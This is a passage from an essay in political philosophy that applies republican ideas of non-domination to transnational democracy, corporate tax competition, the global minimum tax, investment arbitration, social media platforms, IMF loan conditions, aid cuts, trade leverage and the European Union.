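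A society could meet the minimum and still treat some of its members, or foreigners, unjustly. Bohman claims that people who have the minimum can demand improvements themselves, whereas without it they have to wait for somebody else to act. He also says that extreme poverty has much the same effect as tyranny, since destitute people can't use political rights.

### From one people to several

Most theories of democracy assume a single *demos*, a people that makes the laws it lives under. Bohman thinks this assumption now contributes to domination. A people with full control of its state can dominate the foreigners who live there. Governments also hand powers to international agencies that they can't monitor closely, and the agencies may set terms for the citizens they are supposed to serve.

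His alternative is a democracy of several overlapping peoples, or *demoi*. In a summary of the book, *Introducing democracy across borders* (2010), he shows why one people isn't enough even inside a country. American law treats cities as corporations, so they have only the powers that larger units allow them. Where property values determine school budgets, a city also depends on developers who can raise those values, and the surrounding suburbs can ignore how their decisions affect it. Giving the city more independence would solve only part of this, because the suburbs' decisions would still affect it. Merging city and suburbs into a region would only move the problem to the region and its neighbours.

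Bohman concludes that there is no right size for a people, and that the relations between political units matter instead. Each unit should have a partly open agenda, so that people can use their membership of one to raise matters in another. Borders and membership rules must also be on the agenda, which is his sharpest disagreement with Tóth.

Bohman envisages a large federation without a single people or government at the top. According to Buckinx (2009), reviewing *Democracy Across Borders*, he would keep power at the lowest possible level and move it upwards only where that gives citizens more influence over the terms they live under. Communication across borders would connect the units. Bohman expects a "public of publics" rather than a single world audience, and he thinks the internet is well suited to it. Such publics must also be able to affect decisions. He criticises the political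 theorist John Dryzek for relying on informal protest and argument, which give people no reliable way to turn complaints into power.

Bohman says that parts of this already exist, mostly in Europe. Under the EU's Open Method of Coordination, governments agree on common aims in fields such as employment, choose their own means, and then compare results. In "twinning" projects, member states and countries applying to join plan reforms together. He also points to the European Court of Human Rights, where individuals can bring cases against states, and the International Criminal Court, which tries people for crimes such as genocide. (He describes the human rights court as part of the EU, but it belongs to the Council of Europe, a separate and larger organisation.)

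Some of Bohman's examples don't meet his own standard. Officials do most of the work in the Open Method of Coordination, and he grants that it needs to become more democratic. Individuals can send evidence to the International Criminal Court's prosecutor, but they can't open a case.

### Does starting a debate restrain anyone?

The EU has since created something close to a right to start deliberation. Since 2012, a million citizens from at least a quarter of its member states have been able to ask the European Commission to propose a law. In 2020 campaigners submitted about 1.4 million signatures against keeping farm animals in cages. The Commission promised a proposal by the end of 2023 but missed the deadline. The campaigners had put the issue on the agenda, but they couldn't make anyone act on it. Even if the nurse had been working in an EU country, she could not have signed, because only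 EU citizens can.

A right to bring a legal claim can achieve more. In May 2009 Italian ships stopped about 200 people who had left Libya by boat and took them back to Tripoli without examining their cases. Twenty-four of them, from Somalia and Eritrea, sued Italy in the European Court of Human Rights. In 2012 the court ruled unanimously that Italy had violated their rights and ordered compensation. These people had no vote in Italy and had never reached its territory, yet they held its government to account. But in 2017 Italy agreed to support Libya's coastguard, which could stop the boats before they met an Italian ship. The migrants had been able to enforce an existing rule, but they had no part in making the new arrangement.

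Bohman could say that both cases support him, because he wants debate and institutional power to go together. That is a fair reply, but it means the ability to start deliberation isn't enough to prevent domination. People also need someone who is obliged to answer them and who faces consequences for answering badly. National elections impose such consequences on politicians. Bohman says much less about what would impose them across borders.

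### Who guarantees the right?

Pettit holds that freedom can't rest on goodwill, and by that standard rights beyond the state can be quite fragile. The Council of Europe expelled Russia in March 2022 over its invasion of Ukraine, and six months later Russia ceased to be bound by the European Convention on Human Rights. Russians can't take their state to the European Court of Human Rights for anything it has done since. They lost this protection without a vote, at a time when they greatly needed it. States can also put pressure on a court's staff. In 2025 the United States, which has never joined the International Criminal Court, imposed sanctions on the court's prosecutor and several of its judges.

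Bohman expects stability to come from strong connections among many peoples and institutions, not from a central power. A state in a dense network of these connections has more to lose by breaking the rules. This may restrain a moderately powerful state that values its membership, but it does little to restrain one that can do without the network.

Buckinx doubts that public spheres such as the internet can protect weak units from powerful ones, and she argues that only global political institutions can reliably enforce human rights. She is also puzzled that Bohman stops short of proposing a world state, since one could contain several peoples, as Belgium and Switzerland do. His federation would run some of the same risks of unaccountable power as a world state, and the remedies he proposes could work in either.

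### Overlapping peoples and unequal members

Overlapping membership could increase inequality. A consultant with two passports and a residence permit in a third country may be able to raise a complaint in three places. The nurse's mother, who lives on the money her daughter sends, can complain only at home, to a government that doesn't want to hear it. Bohman recognises part of this problem, noting that taking part in international campaigns requires a standing that the world's poorest people lack, and that poorer organisations may end up answering to the richer ones that fund them.

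Another difficulty is that a vote requires a list of voters, whereas anyone can join a discussion. If Lenna's visa rules affect nurses, patients, taxpayers and families abroad, somebody has to determine which of them may vote and how much each vote counts. Putting that question on an open agenda doesn't answer it, because somebody also has to determine who settles the agenda.

Anna Meine, a political theorist at the University of Siegen, gives this difficulty more weight. In *Free states for free citizens!?*, she criticises cosmopolitans for neglecting democratic self-government's need for a bounded group. But she rejects the internationalists' assumption that the group has to be a state. Her "republicanism of plural polities" allows for free polities of different forms and at different levels. Each polity has its own members, and governs some matters alone and others jointly with other polities.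 A person could be a full citizen of several.

The nurse might then become a citizen of the city where she works before she became a citizen of Lenna. She could vote on its buses, its housing and perhaps its hospital. But if Lenna's parliament kept control of visas, her manager would still have power over her, and the city would be in the same position as Bohman's American cities. City citizenship would protect her only if the city helped decide visa policy, or if Lenna let long-term residents vote for its parliament. New Zealand already does something similar by letting noncitizens who don't have to leave by a fixed date vote in national elections after living there for a year. People on temporary work visas can't vote, although the visa rules expose them most.

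## Can a company dominate a state?

The nurse's manager has power over her because Lenna's parliament gave it to him. A company may also have power over the parliament. Pettit worries about multinationals that hint they will move abroad, but a company that could really leave may have this power without hinting.

Suppose companies in Lenna make €10 billion of taxable profit a year and pay 12 per cent of it in tax, so the treasury receives €1.2 billion. One glassmaker earns €3 billion of that profit. The finance minister wants to raise the rate to 15 per cent. Revenue would rise to €1.5 billion if the glassmaker stayed but fall to €1.05 billion if it left. If she considers only revenue, she should drop her plan if she thinks the chance that the glassmaker will leave is above two in three. If she also counts the lost jobs, she should drop it at much lower odds, and the glassmaker's directors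 may never learn that she had considered it.

Ronzoni thinks tax competition can work this way, through anticipation alone. When Israel's parliament considered a minimum tax on large multinationals, speakers in the finance committee feared that it would push large companies to move activity abroad unless new incentives came with it, according to Globes' *האוצר מנסה לקדם מס חברות מינימלי. מה זה אומר?*. The finance ministry responded in December 2025 with a draft law on tax incentives for knowledge-intensive industry.

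Ireland is closer to the glassmaker's case, since its ten largest corporate taxpayers supply more than half of its corporation tax. In 2016 the European Commission ordered Ireland to collect about €13 billion in back taxes from Apple. The Irish government joined Apple in fighting the order and lost in 2024. It said it was defending national control over taxation and giving businesses certainty. Those reasons may have been sincere, but a government that resists collecting that much revenue is presumably also thinking about where companies will invest next.

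Companies can also help a government's opponents. In 2010 Australia's prime minister, Kevin Rudd, proposed a 40 per cent tax on mining companies' unusually high profits, and the companies spent about A$22 million on advertising against it. Rudd's party replaced him that June, for several reasons, and his successor negotiated a much weaker tax with the three largest companies. Honest advertising doesn't dominate anyone, but ministers who remember Rudd may avoid a similar tax even if no mining company contacts them.

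### Is leaving a form of interference?

A company that closes its factory over a proposed tax hasn't obviously done anything to the parliament, which can still pass the tax. Customers are free to change bakers, and we don't usually think they dominate the baker. It isn't clear why a company's freedom to leave should be different.

One answer is that it depends on why the company leaves. If the glassmaker would earn more abroad once the rate is 15 per cent, its departure is ordinary business. If it would still earn more in Lenna but leaves to warn other governments, it is penalizing parliament's choice, which Pettit counts as interference. A false threat to leave also counts, because it misrepresents parliament's options.

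Domination depends on what the company could do, however, so its motives alone can't settle whether it dominates Lenna. The higher rate would cost the glassmaker €90 million a year. If moving would cost it €120 million a year, it has a commercial reason to stay, but with profits of €3 billion it could easily afford to leave. Lenna's budget therefore depends on a choice the company is free to make either way.

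Suppose the glassmaker were instead 300 workshops that each earned €10 million. The higher rate would cost each of them €300,000 a year and moving would cost €200,000, so they would all leave. Lenna's treasury would lose exactly as much as before. But as with the fall in coffee prices, no one would be to blame, because no owner could have prevented the loss. A loyal owner who stayed would have saved Lenna only €1.5 million in tax.

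A single company's exit therefore differs from a market's when the company could stay or leave and its departure alone would do serious damage. The company has less power if a competitor would quickly take over its factory, and more if it would have few costs to write off by leaving. Workshops can acquire the same kind of power as the glassmaker if they agree to decide together through a trade association.

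The objection based on the company's own freedom is weaker than it first appears. On Pettit's view of corporate bodies, a company's freedom to move matters only because of the people behind it. Its shareholders may lose money if it can't move cheaply, but they keep their standing as free persons, which people would lose if their government forbade them to emigrate. Even so, Lenna doesn't have to forbid the glassmaker to leave. It could instead reclaim subsidies from companies that go, tax sales in Lenna wherever the seller is based, or avoid relying so heavily on one employer.

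### Profits that move without a factory

A company can move profits out of a country without moving production. It can place a patent with a subsidiary in a low-tax country and have the rest of the group pay to use it, so the profit appears there.

*The Missing Profits of Nations*, by the economists Thomas Tørsløv, Ludvig Wier and Gabriel Zucman, estimates how much profit multinationals shift to tax havens by comparing profits with wages. In havens, foreign-owned companies reported far more profit for each dollar of wages than local companies did. The paper estimates that multinationals shifted 36 per cent of the profits they made outside their home countries to havens in 2015. Wier and Zucman later estimated that the amount shifted in 2019 was close to $1 trillion, and that governments lost about a tenth of their corporate tax revenue as a result. Other economists think such figures are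 too high, partly because some of the underlying data count the same income twice. The average headline rate of corporate tax fell from 49 per cent in 1985 to 24 per cent in 2018.

In *Catching Capital* (2015), the philosopher Peter Dietsch argues that tax competition takes away citizens' power to decide how large their public budget should be and how much it should redistribute. He thinks companies should pay tax where they benefit from public services. He would also prohibit any tax policy that a state adopts to attract other countries' tax base, if it reduces the fiscal self-determination of states taken together. To judge a policy's purpose, he asks whether the state would still want it if it attracted nothing from abroad.

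Pettit's joint-exercise test needs this kind of standard to identify when a low tax rate is an offence. The standard also applies mainly to states. Much of the pressure on tax rates comes from rival governments and thousands of companies, so it resembles the 300 workshops more than the glassmaker. The figures are good evidence that parliaments have lost control over tax, but weaker evidence that any particular company has gained control over parliaments.

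Pettit and Ronzoni both look to joint action by states, because a company's power over Lenna depends on the company having somewhere better to go. If every country charged at least 15 per cent, the glassmaker would gain much less by leaving, and Lenna wouldn't have to win a contest with it.

But an agreement of this kind gives small states a reason to defect. If Lenna halves its rate from 12 to 6 per cent, it loses €600 million on the profits it already taxes, and it can recover this by attracting another €10 billion of profit. If companies in Dorvany make €300 billion, Lenna needs to attract only about 3 per cent of this, while Dorvany would have to double its tax base to break even if it also halved its rate. Each small state might also reasonably fear that another will cut first.

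### The global minimum tax

In 2021 more than 135 states agreed to a minimum tax of 15 per cent on multinationals with revenue above €750 million, according to the International Bar Association's *Unpicking Pillar Two*. They negotiated it through the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries.

The minimum tax can work even if some states cut their rates. Suppose a large group makes €100 million in Lenna and pays 6 per cent there, €9 million short of the minimum. Under the rules described in GGI's *Cross-border Tax Planning After OECD Pillar Two* (2026), Lenna may collect the difference through a domestic top-up tax. If it doesn't, the parent company's country may, and if neither does, a backstop rule allocates the money to other countries where the group operates. Leaving aside an allowance for payroll and physical assets, the group pays €15 million whatever Lenna does, so undercutting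 other states mostly gives Lenna's revenue away.

Hungary was a prominent holdout. According to Világgazdaság's *Félpénz jött be az adóból* (2026), it had cut its rate, now 9 per cent, to gain an advantage in attracting companies, and in June 2022 it vetoed the EU's version of the tax. Three weeks later the United States gave notice that it was ending its 1979 tax treaty with Hungary, although some people thought the veto was only a pretext. Hungary dropped its veto that December. Its first receipts from the tax were 52.4 billion forints, while its finance ministry had expected 96.4 billion.

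By March 2026, 65 jurisdictions had adopted the tax, according to the OECD's *Keynote address to EU Tax Symposium* (2026). But the United States had withdrawn from the agreement in January 2025, soon after Donald Trump returned to office, and threatened to retaliate against countries that applied top-ups to its companies. In June 2025 the G7 governments accepted an exemption, and a wider group of countries adopted it on 5 January 2026. Mayer Brown's *OECD Pillar Two Side by Side System and New Safe Harbors* (2026) explains that the exemption frees groups with an American parent from both the parent-country rule and the backstop.

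Other countries can seek the same treatment. Simmons & Simmons' *Pillar Two side-by-side arrangements* lists conditions including a headline rate of at least 20 per cent, a domestic minimum of 15 per cent and taxation of companies' foreign income. Only the United States had qualified as of January, according to EY (2026). American groups remain subject to the full rules for 2024 and 2025 and must still pay other countries' domestic top-up taxes. Ireland's finance bill exempts them starting in January 2026 but keeps the Irish domestic top-up, according to Legal 500's *Irish Finance Bill* (2026).

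The exemption brings back some of the temptation to defect. If Lenna repeals its domestic top-up tax, no foreign government except the American one can collect the missing tax on an American group's profits there. The tax lawyers Armitage and Perez (2026) note in *Financier Worldwide Indepth Features Global Tax 2026* that American law generally taxes such income at 14 per cent or more, which limits the gain. But American law also lets a company average the taxes it pays in high-tax and low-tax countries, so Lenna's low rate could still reduce the company's tax bill. Armitage and Perez think the arrangement may encourage companies to locate in the United States.

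States also compete in other ways. Some have devised taxes that apply only to companies whose tax another state would otherwise top up. These states keep the revenue without raising taxes on anyone else. Mondaq's *OECD Releases New Pillar Two Guidance* (2026) reports that under guidance from September, such taxes generally no longer count towards the 15 per cent minimum. Governments can also offer companies refundable credits, which the rules treat more favourably than ordinary tax breaks.

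The minimum tax has made it harder for large companies to play states off against one another, which supports Pettit and Ronzoni's strategy. It has done less about differences in power between states. The United States ended its treaty with Hungary while Hungary was blocking the tax, then left the agreement itself and obtained an exemption. (Pressure that governments apply through tariffs and loans is a separate subject.)

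### Suing a government

Companies can also contest the tax in court. In September 2026 Belgium's constitutional court let an American business group continue its case against the Belgian backstop (Pinner 2026, *US Group Can Fight Belgian Min. Tax Backstop, Court Says*). Belgian courts apply Belgian law, which Belgians can change. But under many investment treaties, foreign investors can bypass national courts and claim damages before an international panel of arbitrators.

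The tobacco company Philip Morris took Uruguay to arbitration in 2010 under a treaty between Uruguay and Switzerland, where some of its subsidiaries were based. Uruguay had required health warnings to cover 80 per cent of each cigarette packet and had allowed only one version of each brand. The company sought about $22 million. In July 2016 the arbitrators rejected all its claims, with one dissenting in part, and ordered it to pay $7 million towards Uruguay's legal costs of about $10.3 million. The company's own legal costs were about $16.9 million.

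Uruguay won and kept its rules, but it had to defend them for six years and was left with more than $3 million in unrecovered costs. Michael Bloomberg's foundation helped pay for the defence, so a country of about 3.4 million people relied partly on a foreign donor's goodwill. Philip Morris's costs were high relative to the size of its claim, which suggests it may also have meant to influence other governments.

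New Zealand announced in 2013 that it would require plain cigarette packets, but held back its law until the outcome of the legal challenges to Australia's similar law was clearer. It passed the law in September 2016, after arbitrators had dismissed Philip Morris's claim against Australia. In a 2018 article, the public health researchers Eric Crosbie and George Thomson linked the delay to the tobacco industry's legal threats. Carolina Moehlecke, a political scientist, found in *The Chilling Effect of International Investment Disputes* (2020) that governments tended to delay similar anti-smoking rules while disputes were pending, though she considers the effect limited. Ireland and Britain approved plain packaging in 2015 without waiting for the Australian case to end.

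Philip Morris could make Uruguay pay to defend a lawful policy whenever it chose, but it would be too strong to say that the company dominated Uruguay, because it couldn't decide the outcome and Uruguay had accepted arbitration by treaty. A state can leave such a treaty, though existing investments usually stay protected for years afterwards. Defending a claim is a minor nuisance to a rich government, but the cost may be enough to stop a poor one from regulating. Research on delays can't easily capture the worst cases, because a health ministry that expects a claim may never draft the law. Repaying a winning state's costs in full and creating a shared defence fund would remove much of this power to impose costs, while investors with sound claims could still sue.

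### Companies that reach the voters

Technology companies may be able to influence a state's decisions through its voters. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) argues that social media companies have this power and that it makes both individuals and political communities unfree. The companies' executives decide how algorithms rank what users see, and can change the ranking without asking users. Hamilton thinks no single state can hold these companies properly to account, because they operate in many countries and develop products faster than governments can regulate them.

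Hamilton argues that users wouldn't free themselves by deleting their accounts. Avoiding the companies altogether would mean giving up much of the internet, including what people need for work. Anyone who did so would still live under politicians and laws chosen by neighbours who had stayed online.

Hamilton's reply about neighbours is his best point, because it explains how a platform can affect a whole people even if each user joined voluntarily. The argument still needs evidence that the power is large. Republicans have to show that a power exists, even if nobody has used it. If changing the ranking of posts can move only a few votes, it gives an executive only a little control over an election. Hamilton says that Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that used Facebook data, swayed election results in the United States and Britain, but researchers have found little evidence that its advertising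 did so. He acknowledges that recent research has eased some fears about algorithms, but then relies on their "potential to influence society", which is the point in dispute.

Two of Hamilton's cases involve a government at least as much as a company. Myanmar's military used Facebook to incite hatred against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, and Facebook had to decide whether to block it. In Turkey, Elon Musk's Twitter (now X) censored some posts before an election at the government's demand. Hamilton observes that the victims had no say over either company. But if Turkey's government could make Twitter comply, the state still had power over the company. The more worrying possibility is that a company answers to whichever government can threaten its business and to nobody else in the country.

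Hamilton recognises that the forced sale of TikTok in the United States and the EU's digital laws have given political communities some control. Both depended on a market that companies were unwilling to lose. Lenna's market is so small that a platform that disliked its rules could withdraw. Developers of frontier AI may have a similar option. Hamilton concludes that people need supranational institutions like the EU to hold such companies accountable. He is probably right that national law isn't enough for small states, but they might also gain a good deal by adopting common rules and enforcing them together, as they have begun to do with tax.

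## When do loans, aid and trade become domination?

Governments also use money to put pressure on one another, usually by making an offer. This is awkward for republicans, because an offer that can be refused doesn't dominate. If a lender offers to lend Lenna €2 billion on condition that it sells its ports, Lenna can say no. Yet governments that accept such loans often feel they have taken orders.

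In his essay *Coercion* (1969), the philosopher Robert Nozick distinguished offers from threats by comparing each proposal with what would otherwise have happened. An offer makes the other person better off than that baseline, and a threat makes them worse off if they refuse. The baseline can be in doubt. In Nozick's example, a master who beats his slave every day proposes to skip tomorrow's beating in return for a favour. This is an offer if the baseline is what usually happens, but a threat if the baseline is how anyone ought to treat the slave.

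States often disagree about the baseline for judging whether a condition on aid is an offer or a penalty. If a donor has paid for a country's clinics for twenty years and then demands something in return, the donor may see this as a new offer, while the recipient sees it as a penalty. Pettit treats a threat to withhold important assistance as interference, but his 2016 essay doesn't explain when a state is entitled to expect that assistance.

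One way to tell whether a loan gives the lender power to dominate is to ask what the lender could demand. Suppose a country called Lenna needs €2 billion by the end of the month for fuel and medicine. One lender would charge 5 per cent a year with no conditions, and another would charge 3 per cent if Lenna sold its ports. Lenna could keep its ports by paying an extra €40 million a year in interest, so the second lender has made an ordinary offer. If the first lender weren't there, Lenna would run out of fuel unless it accepted the second lender's terms, and that lender could demand almost anything.

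Even a sole lender does not necessarily dominate its borrowers. If published rules obliged it to lend to every state that met fixed criteria, it could not demand a borrower's ports in return. An arbitrator with the power to strike out unreasonable terms would have a similar effect. A lender therefore dominates a borrower to the extent that the borrower has no tolerable alternative, the lender sets the terms at its own discretion, and the borrower has no effective way to contest them.

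### The IMF's conditions

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) is close to being a sole lender, because countries usually turn to it when private lenders have withdrawn or would charge ruinous interest. A borrowing government agrees to a programme of policies, and the IMF pays out the loan in instalments after reviews every three or six months, so the government has to keep satisfying it.

*IMF conditionality and development policy space, 1985–2014* (Kentikelenis, Stubbs and King, 2016) reports 55,465 conditions for 131 countries, found in a search of 4,590 loan documents. Mauritania was in IMF programmes for 25 of the 30 years and had 1,058 conditions, while China had 28 in its single programme. The median number of conditions in force per country was about 42 a year between 1996 and 2007, and fell to between 33 and 35 after the 2008 financial crisis. In 2014 Christine Lagarde, then the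 IMF's head, said of its old structural adjustment programmes, "We don't do that any more," but the median that year was back at 44.

The total number of conditions is a poor measure of domination. Kentikelenis and colleagues acknowledge that selling a state company and introducing a sales tax may each count as one condition, and they leave aside whether governments wanted the reforms anyway. Their distinction between quantitative and structural conditions is more useful. A quantitative condition sets a target, such as a limit on borrowing, and lets the government choose how to meet it. For its first four decades the IMF mostly set only quantitative conditions, on the principle that each government should decide whether to raise taxes or cut spending. A structural condition prescribes the means, for example by requiring the sale of the telephone company. Programmes had an average of about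 16 structural conditions in 1998 and 1999, and about 12 in 2014.

The IMF also has discretion over enforcement. A government that misses a binding condition must ask the executive board for a waiver, and staff use their own judgment about the less strict "benchmarks". Votes on the board depend largely on members' financial contributions, so the most frequent borrowers have few votes. Axel Dreher, Jan-Egbert Sturm and James Vreeland found in a 2015 article that the IMF attached about 30 per cent fewer conditions to loans for countries with a temporary seat on the UN Security Council. A seat doesn't improve a country's finances, so the likely explanation is that powerful IMF members wanted its vote. If so, loan terms depend partly on what those members want.

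Defenders of loan conditions point out that the IMF lends its members' money and must get it back before lending it again. Without conditions it would probably lend less, and countries that can't borrow elsewhere would suffer most. Conditions can also restrain governments that have wrecked their country's finances. A finance minister who can't persuade the cabinet to end a corrupt fuel subsidy may welcome them.

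That minister is like a smoker who asks a friend to hide the cigarettes, except that the smoker can ask for them back. If voters elect a new government halfway through the programme, it inherits the conditions that the old one accepted. A lender's need to be repaid is a good reason to set deficit targets, but a much weaker reason to tell a parliament which companies to sell. The IMF says that it has cut back its conditions and now sets minimum levels of social spending. But in 2007, after an earlier effort to cut them back, its own evaluation office still found the conditions "very detailed, not obviously critical, and often felt to be intrusive".

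In *A Thousand Cuts* (2023), Kentikelenis and Stubbs link the austerity in IMF programmes to greater poverty and inequality. This is a serious criticism of the policies, but it doesn't show who controlled them, because a parliament can freely choose harmful policies or have good ones imposed on it by a lender.

### Argentina's election

IMF conditions at least apply to whoever governs, whereas the United States tied its support for Argentina in 2025 to an election result. That October, it agreed to support Argentina's currency by swapping up to $20 billion for pesos. Days later, less than two weeks before midterm elections, Donald Trump received Argentina's president, Javier Milei, at the White House and said that if Milei won, the United States would stay with him, and "if he doesn't win, we're gone" (Cyprus Mail, 2025). Trump's treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, added that a return to the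 policies of the Peronists, the main opposition, "would cause a rethink". Argentine shares fell, and short-term interest rates on pesos rose above 100 per cent, according to the Buenos Aires Times' *Trump says 'we're gone' if Milei loses vote, rattling market* (2025).

Milei's party won. *Trump's bailout push for Milei sways Argentina's politics* (Rebossio, 2025) reports that economic anxiety and the prospect of the bailout helped shift voters, though nobody can say by how much. Argentina drew only $2.5 billion, an eighth of the total, and had repaid it by January, according to *Argentina pays US swap line, bondholders in boost for Milei* (Buenos Aires Times, 2026).

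A lender may reasonably want to know whether the next government will repay, and it could meet that concern by setting terms that apply whichever party wins. Trump instead attached a penalty to the vote, so Argentines who wanted to vote against Milei had to weigh the risk of a currency crisis. An IMF condition limits what a government can do with its mandate, but Trump's condition interfered with the voters' means of controlling their government.

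Argentina was only partly at Washington's mercy, because it had an IMF programme and a separate currency swap with China, which Bessent said it didn't have to end. It also had no prior claim to American dollars. But once markets relied on the promise of those dollars, Trump could hurt Argentina just by talking about withdrawing it.

### When the donor leaves

In January 2025 Trump froze American foreign aid and began to dismantle USAID, the agency that managed much of it. By March his administration had cut 83 per cent of USAID's programmes, and the agency's staff had fallen from over 10,000 to fewer than 300, as allAfrica's *South Africa* (2025) reports. Clinics shut without warning and patients ran out of HIV medicine.

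Countries that had funded most of their own programmes coped better with the loss of US aid. The United States had funded 80 to 90 per cent of some countries' HIV programmes but only 17 per cent of South Africa's, according to Physicians for Human Rights (PHR 2026). Chatham House's *Africa after USAID* (2025) estimates that Nigeria lost more than $600 million, over a fifth of its annual health budget. Governments could try to replace the money. Walker's *USAID's aid freeze, implications for Nigeria's education sector* (2026) describes how Nigeria made education the third-largest sector in its budget. Ethiopia announced a new tax on all workers, according to Nigeria Health Watch.

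They could not contest the decision. Campaign groups sued in American courts to make the administration spend $4 billion that Congress had approved, but in September 2025 the Supreme Court let the freeze stand, partly because the law probably doesn't allow private organisations to bring such cases (JURIST, *US Supreme Court lets Trump freeze $4 billion in foreign aid*, 2025). A Zambian patient or health minister had even fewer ways to challenge it.

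For republican theorists, the recipients were just as dependent before 2025. The United States had paid for HIV treatment for two decades under presidents of both parties, and health ministries planned as if this would continue.

A donor who saves millions of lives can dominate the people it helps, while a country that gives nothing can't. That may seem perverse, but calling the relationship dominating doesn't mean the donor should never have helped. HIV treatment lasts for life, so a donor who starts it leads patients and ministries to rely on continued treatment. The donor can eventually stop paying, but it has a responsibility to give enough notice for someone else to take over.

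The agreements that replaced USAID's programmes gave Washington more opportunity to change recipients' policies than the agency's closure did, which wasn't mainly an attempt to do that. By November 2026, 36 countries had signed health agreements worth $16 billion in American money, a drop of 34 per cent as calculated by the research organisation KFF, according to KJZZ's *Trump's global health strategy is emerging. What will the Democratic Congress say?* (2026).

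About 1.3 million Zambians rely on HIV treatment supplied through an American programme. *U.S. Hints at Pressure On Zambia to Trade Health Aid for Minerals* (Nolen, 2026) quotes a draft State Department memo that recommended showing a willingness to "publicly take support away from Zambia on a massive scale". The aim was to make Zambia sign a deal giving the United States more access to its minerals. According to a report published by the Pulitzer Center, the department said that none of its health agreements contained provisions on critical minerals. Africanews (2026) reported that the outgoing American ambassador blamed Zambian officials for not engaging with the talks since January. After a public outcry, negotiators separated minerals from the health agreement, and Zambia signed it in October 2026.

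However, Cullinan (2026), in *Controversy, Secrecy And Suffering After Year One*, reports that Ghana, Zimbabwe and Namibia rejected the terms, mainly because the United States wanted sensitive health data. Zimbabwe lost its American health aid. The United States also denied South Africa further aid, largely over its measures against apartheid-era injustice and its case against Israel at the International Court of Justice. Bringing a case there is surely a choice that every state could have.

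These refusals show that governments could resist the offers, and Zambia's delay seems to have won it better terms. But a government that pays for most of its patients' treatment can refuse much more safely than one whose patients would run out of pills.

The new agreements could still reduce dependence. GZERO Media's *Where the US is cutting deals in Africa* notes that many African governments disliked a system in which foreign organisations set priorities, and that direct agreements might give their ministries more control. The United States offered Nigeria about $2 billion over five years if it raised its own health spending by $3 billion. A country that eventually funds its own health care is harder to threaten. But the US government has not published the agreements, so citizens can't easily find out what their ministers have promised. Campaigners have challenged the terms in Kenya and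 the Democratic Republic of Congo.

### How trade creates power

The economist Albert Hirschman explained in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) how trade can give one country power over another even when both profit from it. Each can threaten to stop trading, and the threat is stronger when it comes from the country that could more easily do without the trade.

Suppose Lenna and Dorvany trade goods worth €20 billion a year. Dorvany's economy is worth €1,000 billion and Lenna's €50 billion, so the trade equals 2 per cent of Dorvany's economy and 40 per cent of Lenna's. If the trade stopped, and each country lost income worth a quarter of it while companies looked for new partners, each would lose €5 billion. That would be an unpleasant loss of half a per cent of Dorvany's income, but Lenna would lose a tenth of its income and fall into a depression.

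Hirschman saw that generous trade terms could increase one state's power over another. In the 1930s Nazi Germany paid south-eastern European countries high prices for their crops, which gave their exporters a reason to want good relations with Berlin. By 1938 Germany accounted for more than half of Bulgaria's trade, while Bulgaria accounted for less than 2 per cent of Germany's. A Bulgarian exporter could have refused any of these contracts, but together they made Bulgaria so dependent on Germany that it could hardly refuse German demands.

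Canada is far richer than Bulgaria was, but its trade is similarly lopsided. Its goods trade with the United States in 2024 equalled about a third of Canada's economy but less than 3 per cent of the American one. Canada had enacted a 3 per cent tax on large technology companies' revenue from Canadian users, with the first payments due on 30 June 2025. On 27 June Trump broke off trade talks because of the tax and said he would set a new tariff within a week. Two days later Canada's government announced it would withdraw the tax, and the talks resumed.

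Trump's defenders could call this justified retaliation, since most of the companies that would have paid the tax were American. They arguably had a fair complaint, because states might not all be able to impose taxes designed to fall on foreigners at once. The two countries' trade agreement, though, already provided a way to settle this. The Biden administration had opened a dispute over the tax in August 2024, which could have gone to an independent panel, but Trump decided the matter himself.

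Canada's decision may well have been prudent. Its parliamentary budget officer had estimated that the tax would raise C$7.2 billion over five years, and a trade war could have cost much more. But giving way didn't reduce Trump's power to make another demand. In August he raised the tariff on Canadian goods outside the trade agreement to 35 per cent, and in October he ended the talks again, this time over a television advertisement by the province of Ontario.

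### Remedies and their costs

A state that can't pay its debts has no bankruptcy court to go to, as a company does. In 2001 Anne Krueger, then second in command at the IMF, proposed a procedure under which a majority of a state's creditors could bind the rest to a settlement. The United States opposed it, and the IMF shelved it in 2003. Zambia defaulted in 2020 and took until 2024 to settle with its bondholders. An impartial tribunal could decide how much a state was able to repay, so that no creditor could dictate the terms. Lenders would probably charge higher interest, though. If Lenna owed €20 billion, an extra half a percentage point would eventually cost it €100 million a year, even if it never used the tribunal.

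The rule that aid be multilateral suggests having several donors, but they may all leave at once. Chatham House's *US pressure on Zambia shows that Western aid has become nakedly transactional* (2026) reports that G7 countries are giving 28 per cent less in 2026 than in 2024. A strict limit on each donor's share would also reduce the total aid available. In a fund of €100 million, for example, one donor might give €60 million and many small donors the rest. If no donor may supply more than a quarter of the fund, the large donor must cut its contribution to about €13 million, and the fund shrinks by almost half.

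It would be better to accept the €60 million and make it harder for the donor to withdraw. The donor could pay several years in advance or commit to a long notice period. This would also make it harder for the donor to stop paying if a government stole the money, so the fund would need independent auditors with the power to suspend payments.

Trade is harder to protect by contract, as Canada found, so a small country needs other partners. Suppose Lenna moves €15 billion of its trade with Dorvany elsewhere. If trade between the two then stopped, Lenna would lose 2.5 per cent of its income instead of 10 per cent, and it could survive that. It would still lose twenty times as large a share of its income as Dorvany would, because Dorvany's economy is twenty times larger. If the new partners were 4 per cent more expensive, the move would cost Lenna €600 million a year. Canada is doing something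 similar, and aims to double its exports to countries other than the United States within a decade.

The German philosopher Johann Gottlieb Fichte went much further in 1800 and proposed that a state close itself to foreign commerce. Jubb (2023), in *Taking back control*, connects this proposal with an eighteenth-century worry called "jealousy of trade". Competition for markets made states more hostile to one another, so they reorganised their domestic politics to survive, and then competed even harder. Closing its borders to trade would take a state out of this competition, but a country of Lenna's size would be imposing Dorvany's embargo on itself.

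## Does the European Union keep its member states free?

Lenna would ruin itself by closing its borders, but it could instead join Dorvany in a union whose rules bind them both. The European Union is the most ambitious attempt at such a union. Its 27 members make common laws on trade, farming, pollution and much else, and a shared court interprets them. Germany has about 84 million people and Malta just over half a million. The Union might keep Germany from dominating Malta, or it might give Germany and its allies new ways to do so.

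### Control at two levels

In *A Republican Europe of States* (2019), Richard Bellamy, a political theorist at University College London, sets two conditions for a union of states to leave its members free. Citizens must have equal influence and control over their own state, and the states' elected representatives must have equal influence and control over the rules between states. He calls this arrangement republican intergovernmentalism.

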